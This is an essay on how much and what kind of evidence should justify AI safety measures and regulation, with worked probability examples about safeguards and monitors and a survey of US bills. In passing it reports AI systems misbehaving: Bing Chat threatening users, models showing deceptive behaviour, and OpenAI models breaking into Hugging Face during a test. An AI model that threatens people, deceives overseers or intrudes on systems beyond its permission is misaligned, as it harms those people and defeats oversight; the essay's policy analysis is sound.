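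Jeremy Howick, who defends evidence hierarchies, has criticised the thesis. Two cases from medicine give his side some support. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieved pain. In the 1980s they also gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths, until a randomised trial found more deaths with the drugs than with a placebo. Howick does accept reasoning from mechanisms if the account of the mechanism is "not incomplete".

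These cases are good reasons not to require evidence of mechanism, but they don't justify ignoring it. Its value depends on how well people understand the mechanism. Nobody needs a trial to establish that an agent on an isolated computer can't reach the internet. People understand much less about why a model behaves well after a certain kind of training, so a plausible explanation deserves little weight until somebody has tested it.

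### Ranking within a question

A perfect trial of a filter's effect would not show what the filter costs or whether people will accept it. *Evidence, hierarchies, and typologies* (Petticrew and Roberts, 2003) suggests a matrix that matches types of question to types of research. Similarly, *What Constitutes “Good” Evidence for Public Health and Social Policy-making* (Parkhurst and Abeysinghe, 2016) argues that hierarchies rank evidence of effect, while policymakers also have to consider acceptability, fairness and rights. Each kind of research has its own standard of quality, so a survey needs a good sample, and someone observing a workplace needs to spend enough time there.

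For an AI safeguard, the comparisons might look like this:

| Question | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reduce harm? | A large randomised trial | A before-and-after comparison |
| Do staff carry it out? | Logs that staff can't alter | The company's own description |
| What does it cost? | Audited accounts and a study of users' losses | A forecast by a company that opposes the rule |
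| Do people accept it? | A random-sample survey that mentions the drawbacks | An opt-in poll that mentions none |

It makes sense to rank studies that answer the same question. If two studies of a filter differ only in that one assigned it at random and the other let users choose, the randomised study deserves more trust. A survey and a trial answer different questions, so it makes no sense to rank them or to use one to overrule the other.

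Cost and acceptability hardly matter if a measure does nothing, so someone might still put effect first. That argument is about which question to ask first rather than which evidence should outrank the others, and starting with another question may be quicker. For example, nobody needs to run a trial of a safeguard that would be illegal.

Even questions about effect can need different rankings of evidence. According to Stegenga, most medical trials are better at detecting benefits than harms, and doctors discover most serious harms through observation after a drug is approved. An AI filter might, in rare cases, block an urgent question from someone who has swallowed poison. User complaints would probably reveal this long before a trial with a few hundred participants did.

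Matching evidence to questions is open to abuse, because an official who dislikes the evidence on harm could decide afterwards that the real question was fairness. Srinivasa Vittal Katikireddi, who commented on an earlier version of Parkhurst and Abeysinghe's paper, objected that policy goals are often not set beforehand and that using evidence helps to set them. Parkhurst and Abeysinghe accept this but want officials to make their goals explicit. That protects against abuse only if officials state their goals before the results arrive.

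Defenders of hierarchies often reply, as Blunt reports in *Are hierarchies history?*, that their critics attack an outdated, rigid version. GRADE, for instance, lets a panel rate a good observational study above a poor trial. Stegenga replies that this amounts to abandoning the hierarchy, and considers scoring tools with up to 35 items more informative, though they have problems too. The dispute is partly about what "hierarchy" means. A reader who knows nothing else about two studies of an effect should trust the randomised one more. That preference should shrink or disappear as the reader learns how well researchers ran each study.

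### Four ways to reach a verdict

Suppose a company has to decide whether a monitor stops its AI agents from deleting customers' files by mistake. A small randomised trial found no significant benefit. But engineers traced a sample of attempted deletions and saw the monitor catch them. Recorded losses also fell in one office after another as the company introduced the monitor there. The company could combine this evidence in four ways.

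| Rule | Verdict on the monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked evidence decides alone | Reject it | Ignores everything except the trial |
| Each kind of evidence must pass a minimum | Reject it, if the trial must show a significant benefit | One weak study can veto a good measure |
| Evaluators weight the scores and add them | Depends on the weights | A good score can hide a failure |
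| All the evidence updates a probability | 83 per cent likely to work, if the sources are independent | Somebody has to judge how telling each result is |

The calculation behind the last row uses odds:

odds after a result = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the monitor works / chance of the result if it doesn't

Suppose the trial had a 24 per cent chance of finding a significant benefit if the monitor works, and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. The chances of finding no significant benefit are then 76 and 95 per cent respectively, a likelihood ratio of 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8. If the company began with even odds, a null result lowers the probability that the monitor works only to 0.8 / 1.8, or 44 per cent.

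Suppose the engineers' findings are twice as likely if the monitor works as if it doesn't, and the pattern across offices is three times as likely. If the two are independent, their joint ratio is 2 × 3 = 6. The odds that the monitor works then rise from 0.8 to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which is a probability of 4.8 / 5.8, or 83 per cent. A company that relied only on the trial, with its ratio of 0.8, would ignore evidence with a ratio of 6.

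Doctors had to weigh different kinds of evidence when they assessed ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies with failing lungs. According to Deaton and Cartwright, deaths fell from 80 to 20 per cent in the inventors' early work. In the first randomised trial, the only baby given ordinary treatment died and all 11 given ECMO lived. In the second, four of ten babies died with ordinary treatment and none of nine died with ECMO. If ECMO made no difference, all four deaths would have occurred in the ordinary treatment group about 5.4 per cent of the time, so the second trial alone narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. Together with the earlier results, it makes a strong case for ECMO, even if better nursing explains part of the first fall in deaths.

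Minimum standards suit requirements that nothing else can make up for, such as legality. They work badly for several pieces of evidence about the same question, and adding more of them makes a worthwhile measure more likely to fail. If a measure has an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of four standards, it has only a 41 per cent chance of meeting them all.

Adding scores avoids the veto, but the verdict can depend on the weights. Suppose the trial scores 3 out of 10, the engineers' findings 7 and the pattern across offices 8. With weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the total is 4.8. With weights of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, it is 5.7. If the pass mark is 5, the choice of weights determines whether the measure passes. Averaging also gives no credit for agreement. Two independent findings that each score 7 still average 7, although together they are better evidence than either alone.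 Adding scores for different questions is worse, and EMMIE's developers advise against it.

Updating a probability is the best of the four for judging an effect, because each result counts according to how informative it is. But the probability isn't enough to decide whether to adopt the monitor. In *Two Dogmas of Evidence Hierarchies*, Blunt rejects the assumption that decisions based on the strongest evidence are the most likely to be good. A safeguard that is certain to prevent 1 per cent of losses is worth less than one that costs the same and has a 60 per cent chance of preventing half of them, because the second would prevent 30 per cent on average.

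### When sources share a mistake

The figure of 83 per cent is too high if the two favourable findings could be wrong for the same reason. The general formula is

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among cases where A has occurred

Suppose the engineers and the offices both relied on one log of deletions. There is a 10 per cent chance that installing the monitor broke the log, so that it missed many deletions and both findings would have looked favourable whatever the truth. If the log is sound, the chance of both findings is 45 per cent if the monitor works and 7.5 per cent if it doesn't, which gives the ratio of 6. Allowing for the fault, the chances are

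if the monitor works: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505

if it doesn't: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.075 = 0.1675

The ratio falls to about 3.0. The trial checked files against backups, so its ratio stays at 0.8, and the probability that the monitor works is 71 per cent. If the chance of a broken log were 20 per cent, that probability would be 63 per cent.

More evidence from the same log would hardly help. A third favourable finding, again three times as likely if the monitor works as if it doesn't, would raise the joint ratio from 3.0 to only about 3.5, whereas three independent findings would give 18. Checking the log against the backups would be more useful, because if the log proved sound, the ratio for the first two findings would return to 6.

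Selective reporting does similar damage. Ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the monitor's favor, would together multiply the odds by about 58. If the developer had withheld ten others that counted equally against the monitor, all twenty would leave the odds unchanged. Evaluators who update probabilities therefore need the same protection as those who use a hierarchy. They should fix the list of studies in advance, and preferably also the ratio they will assign to each possible result.

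### Fast models, few developers, rare harms

AI models change quickly, which makes Cartwright's objection more serious. Suppose a trial has an 80 per cent chance of a positive result if a safeguard works on the model tested, and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. A positive result has a ratio of 16 and raises even odds to 94 per cent. Then the developer releases a new model. Say there is a 60 per cent chance that the safeguard's success or failure carries over, and that otherwise the old result reveals nothing about the new model. In that case, the chance of the old result is simply the average of 80 and 5 per cent, or 42.5 per cent. For the new model, the ratio is

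(0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.425) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.425) = 0.65 / 0.20 = 3.25

The probability that the safeguard works on the new model is 76 per cent. A before-and-after comparison on that model with a ratio of 4 would give 80 per cent, so the lower-ranked study would be slightly better evidence. Knowing how the safeguard works also becomes more useful, because it helps evaluators judge whether the old result applies to the new model. Model turnover matters less where researchers can repeat a trial automatically on each new model, as they can with many tests of agents. Repeating trials also gives developers more results to choose from, which strengthens the case for fixing rules in advance.

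There are too few leading developers to assign whole companies at random, so if only randomized trials counted, most laws would have no admissible evidence of effect. Having so few developers also makes shared errors more likely. Two universities may publish separate studies that both rely on one company's logs, and an evaluator who treats them as independent will be too confident. But outsiders have reason to distrust evidence that a developer controls, which makes random assignment more valuable for the filters and monitors that a developer can switch on and off.

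For rare harms, a trial can test whether a filter blocks dangerous answers but not whether blocking them prevents attacks. Suppose evaluators are 95 per cent sure that the filter blocks dangerous answers and, if it does, 50 per cent sure that blocking them prevents attacks. They would then be only about 48 per cent sure that the filter prevents attacks by blocking answers. A larger trial would add 2 percentage points to that figure if it raised the 95 per cent to 99. A study of what people do after a refusal would add 19 points if it raised the 50 per cent to 70.

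## How much evidence is needed before acting?

A regulator who is only 48 per cent sure that a filter prevents attacks may still be right to require it, depending on what the filter costs and how bad the attacks would be. The regulator could also wait for better evidence, but an attack might come first. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

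### The threshold for acting

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L and has a probability p of happening if nobody prevents it. A measure costs C and averts a share e of the loss. The expected totals are

without the measure: pL

with the measure: C + p(1 − e)L

The measure is worth having if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

If a measure costs 1 and would avert half of a loss of 100, it is worth taking once the probability of the disaster exceeds 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2 per cent. A government that was 97 per cent sure the disaster would never happen should still pay for it, because the remaining 3 per cent is above that threshold.

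The value of e should reflect doubts about whether the measure works. If the filter has a 48 per cent chance of averting half the loss and otherwise averts none, e is 0.24 and the threshold rises to 4.2 per cent. A drastic measure, such as a ban, that cost 40 and was certain to avert half the loss would need a probability of 80 per cent. The same forecast can therefore justify a filter but not a ban, so no single standard of evidence suits every AI safety measure. The formula also treats a loss of 100 as 100 times as bad as a loss of 1. People who especially want to avoid catastrophes would act at a lower probability.

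### When waiting pays

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also act later. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that the disaster is on its way, and a study will settle whether it is. A government that acts now may waste money on a danger that doesn't exist, while one that waits may be too late. Acting now is better if

p × d × (eL − C) > (1 − p) × s × C

where d is the chance that a disaster already on its way strikes before the study ends, and s is the share of the cost that the government can't recover if it cancels the measure. The left side is the expected loss from waiting and the right side is the expected waste from acting.

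With the figures above and a d of 20 per cent, waiting has an expected cost of 0.03 × 0.2 × 49, or 0.29. Acting now wastes 0.97 on average if none of the measure's cost can be recovered, but only about 0.10 if nine-tenths of it can. The government should wait in the first case and act in the second, although the danger and the evidence are the same in both. If d were 70 per cent, waiting would have an expected cost of 1.03, and the government should act now even if it could recover none of the measure's cost.

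A company can reverse a filter fairly easily by switching it off. A licensing agency is much harder to abolish once companies have planned around its licences and it has hired staff. Waiting can also be irreversible if people download a dangerous model in the meantime.

A study is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a study has a 28 per cent chance of detecting the danger if it is real, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The Active Site trial had the same 28 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. Finding nothing would lower the probability of disaster from 3 to 2.3 per cent, which is still above the 2 per cent threshold, and finding something would raise it. The government would adopt the measure either way, so it would gain nothing by waiting. A study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the danger could be worth waiting for, because finding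 nothing would lower the probability to about 0.6 per cent.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In their 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argue that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard" (quoted by Casper and colleagues). The threshold formula partly supports this, since the drastic measure needed a probability of 80 per cent and the mild one only 2 per cent.

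Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the state's governor. The report counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harms. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode, for example, to predict that it would do great damage. The report also recommends policies that generate evidence, such as requiring companies to publish safety information, protecting whistleblowers and collecting incident reports.

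Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that the evidence governments already have is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also learn most about whatever is easiest to measure. They can easily spot a model's openly hostile statements about a social group and train it not to make them, but subtler prejudices remain.

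Unprecedented failures are a further difficulty, because there is no record of them to learn from. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth. At 95 per cent confidence, nine successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

Industry ties may bias the evidence as well. Casper and colleagues report that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article, including a vice-president at Meta, had company affiliations that it did not disclose. A later note acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but didn't list them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the article's argument, which readers can check for themselves.

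Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

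These examples prove that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not how often it is one. People remember tobacco and fossil fuels because the dangers were real, and a fair test would also count the alarms that turned out to be false. The two cases are better support for compulsory disclosure, because in both industries the companies knew more than the public did. According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies had documented climate risks internally.

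### Should guesses drive policy?

Some sceptics reject calculations like the ones above because nobody knows p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

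*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post for the effective altruism community, compares forecasts about AI with a city's forecasts for a new railway. Politicians who want the railway produce an optimistic spreadsheet, and their opponents produce a pessimistic one. The post argues that putting made-up numbers into a model does not turn them into evidence.

The railway comparison is a good reason to distrust precise results. With a threshold of 2 per cent, changing a forecast from 1 to 3 per cent reverses the decision, and experts' estimates of the risk of an epidemic differ by far more than that. But a government can't avoid the decision by refusing to estimate the risk, because, as one reader replied to the post, keeping the status quo is a decision too. A government that rejects the measure in the example is acting as though the probability were below 2 per cent.

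The post replies that money spent on AI risk could instead go to a cause with better evidence. That is a reasonable argument about dividing a charity's budget, but it is weaker against a rule for AI companies, because the money they save by not complying won't go to global health.

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. The sceptical post accepts preparing for AI threats as part of a country's general preparations for unknown crises, as Finland does. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do. They and the California report recommend outside evaluations, whistleblower protection and incident reports. The two sides still disagree, mostly about when weak evidence justifies strict limits.

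### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify delaying substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation, which can supply the missing evidence.

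"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 policies that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one. Voluntary disclosure may not be enough, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court.

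One objection is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the disclosed facts persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. A more serious weakness is that disclosure prevents harm only if somebody acts on it in time. If a disaster is likely to happen before anyone has read the reports, a government also needs safeguards.

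Another approach is to choose measures that people would not regret even if the danger never appeared. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, apply this idea to AI systems that automate AI research. They want measures that target only activities with a risk of serious and irreversible harm, do little to slow the spread of existing AI, and cost little or bring clear benefits anyway. The measures should also not put cautious developers at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. For example, they recommend a law requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research.

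Such measures have a low C but usually also a low s, so a low cost alone does not justify them. A measure that costs 0.1 and averts 2 per cent of a loss of 100 is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster exceeds 5 per cent. The earlier measure cost ten times as much but was worthwhile at any probability above 2 per cent, because it averted 25 times as much of the loss. A government that adopted only cheap measures might greatly regret not doing more if disaster struck, even if it would have little to regret otherwise.

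### If-then commitments

People who demand more evidence can be asked what evidence would be enough. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, asked critics of regulation this question in 2024 and recommended "if-then commitments" as the answer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model.

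In Karnofsky's main example, the "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has this ability, the developer would have to offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and store it securely enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. People can accept this commitment whether they expect the capability next year or never, because those who never expect it also expect the commitment to require little more than the testing.

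It is hard to know when a model has reached the tripwire. Developers can't ask novices to make a real weapon, so they rely on uplift trials with harmless tasks or on quick tests of whether a model can answer biology questions. A model that fails easy questions probably can't guide a novice through the whole process, but passing them doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, requiring safeguards once tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near.

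Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is the best-known attempt to put the idea into practice. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led it to build better classifiers and that stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons proved feasible. But the company's models fell into a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that such uncertain evidence was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act.

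In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company feared falling behind less careful competitors. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause was unlikely, and on balance they prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

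*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause because AI models have already met conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as deceptive behaviour. The argument illustrates how people can come to accept behaviour that would once have alarmed them, but it doesn't prove that anybody broke a promise, because it is easy to choose conditions after they have been met. A commitment is more useful if somebody writes down the exact test beforehand and an outsider decides whether the model has passed.

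### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence can't show whether a risk is above or below the threshold for acting, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold for holding back a model is a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.5 to 5 per cent. The developer may release the model if the regulator has to prove that the risk is above 2 per cent, but not if the developer has to prove that it is below 2 per cent.

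Drug companies bear the burden of proof. They have to test a new medicine and satisfy a regulator before they sell it. The argument for treating AI developers the same way is that they know most about their models, can best afford to test them, and would no longer gain anything by not looking for dangers. Anthropic accepted a limited version of this burden in May 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

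However, a drug has a stated use and dose, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. The harms that matter most may also be too rare to test for. By the rule of three, showing that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. If a law required more proof than any developer could supply, it would in effect ban new models. A workable law would have to set a standard developers can meet, such as the "strong argument" against a significant increase in catastrophic risk that Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry.

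### From SB 1047 to Congress

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to shut those models down. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, so it could miss small dangerous models and burden harmless uses of large ones.

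Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without saying what evidence would have been enough. In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom's call for safety protocols was hard to reconcile with vetoing a bill that would have required developers to write and follow them.

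He did ask for the California report, which appeared in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists and that OpenAI expected its models to soon be able to help novices make known biological threats. Nine months of waiting had produced evidence mostly about the danger rather than about which safeguards work.

State bills shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, largely regulates developers' processes, though California is still working out how to verify what they disclose. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, which his administration saw as an obstacle to competing with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy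 Roundup*).

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the shift in the federal debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI took responsibility, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let the government intervene directly.

The first, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent checks. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is an if-then commitment with the force of law, but the word "imminent" could set the standard of evidence too high. Suppose a suspension causes a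 loss of 5 and averts 90 per cent of a loss of 100. It is worth ordering once the probability of disaster passes 5.6 per cent. If courts took "imminent" to mean more likely than not, the secretary would have to wait until the probability passed 50 per cent, nine times that threshold.

The second, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. The bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in, which preceded the bill, began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it.

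The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. In September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with the president that relies largely on companies to arrange their own internal and external audits (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Democrats will control Congress from January and are expected to push for binding rules.

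A bill from November, the American AI Security Act, comes closer to the way governments approve drugs. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a powerful model before its release, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer would have to hand over the model and its test results, and would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, whereas a drug company has to wait for approval.

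The strength of any such review depends on the agency that carries it out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about a similar proposal, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. The institute adds that because there are only about five leading developers to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.
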